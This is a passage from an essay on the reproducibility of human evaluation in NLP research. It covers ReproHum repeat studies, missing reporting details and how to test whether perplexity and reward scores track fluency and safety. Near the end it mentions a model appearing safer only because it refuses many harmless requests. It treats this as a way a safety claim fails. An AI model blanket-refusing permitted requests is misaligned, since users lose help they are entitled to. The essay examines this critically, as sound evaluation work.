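A human study is convincing only if a different team with different raters would reach a similar result. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) concludes that researchers use such varied methods and quality criteria that results are hard to compare across papers. *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) adds that it is generally unclear which evaluations should give similar results. Raters in two studies of "coherence" may have answered different questions, just as two automatic coherence scores can measure different things.

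ReproHum is a project that organises repeats of published human evaluations to test how reproducible they are. One of its reports, *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), notes that earlier work on reproducibility mostly concerned automatic measures. In another, *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), Loakman and Lin had people rank three explanations of a fact-check for each of 40 inputs by how much of the relevant information each explanation covered. The results differed slightly from the originals but supported the same conclusions. One successful repeat is little evidence about the field as a whole, and the project's founders have been pessimistic. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Belz and colleagues with the phrase "reproducibility crisis" in its title.

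Other researchers can't repeat a human evaluation study if its report leaves out details of the method. In their survey, Card and colleagues found that the number of ratings per text was missing for 34% of experiments and the number of raters was missing for 28%. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a standard form for recording these and other choices.

A human evaluation study should report its sample size and a significance test. An older safety paper by Khalatbari and colleagues gives neither. It reports that Mechanical Turk workers found its chatbot almost five times as fluent as one rival and nearly six times as fluent as another, probably meaning the ratio of wins to losses. The chatbot's perplexity was 7.3, against 15.7 for the first rival and 8.1 for the second, so human preference was stronger where the difference in perplexity was smaller. This would be interesting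 evidence about perplexity, but readers can't tell whether it came from 50 comparisons or 5,000.

### Results that would decide the question

Suppose researchers ran the fluency part of this design on AdaSearch and best-of-30, with 800 pairs and a margin of 45%. If AdaSearch's interval were 47% to 54%, the claim that it doesn't sacrifice fluency would hold. Quamar and colleagues would have drawn a correct conclusion from perplexity, but they would also have expected a large improvement in fluency from the drop in perplexity from 34.80 to 10.65, and people would have seen none.

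To show that perplexity measures fluency, a study would have to find that readers rank ten or more systems for fluency in roughly the same order as their perplexity scores, including systems whose outputs have unusually low perplexity. To show that reward measures safety, a study would have to find the same kind of agreement, using raters who can recognise the harm, and also find that systems that optimise the reward are as safe as their scores predict. If the scores passed these tests, researchers could reasonably rely on them for similar methods and prompts, with only occasional human checks.

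An interval entirely below 45% would refute the fluency claim, because readers would have found the writing worse by more than the margin even though perplexity improved. A reward-based safety claim would fail if specialists found at least as much harm as before in answers with clearly higher rewards, and the interval was narrow enough to rule out a worthwhile improvement. It would also fail as a claim about useful safety if the harm disappeared only because the model refused many more harmless requests. One such failure would show that researchers can't rely on the score for that kind of method, though it could still be useful elsewhere.

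Many possible studies would be inconclusive. If the interval for a model's win rate on fluency runs from 40% to 54%, the model could be meaningfully less fluent than its rival or slightly more fluent. A comparison that pools ties with wins can't show which model won more often, and one that uses only harmful prompts can't distinguish careful answers from blanket refusals. If raters miss deliberately damaged text or planted errors, their ratings are weak evidence for or against the automatic score.
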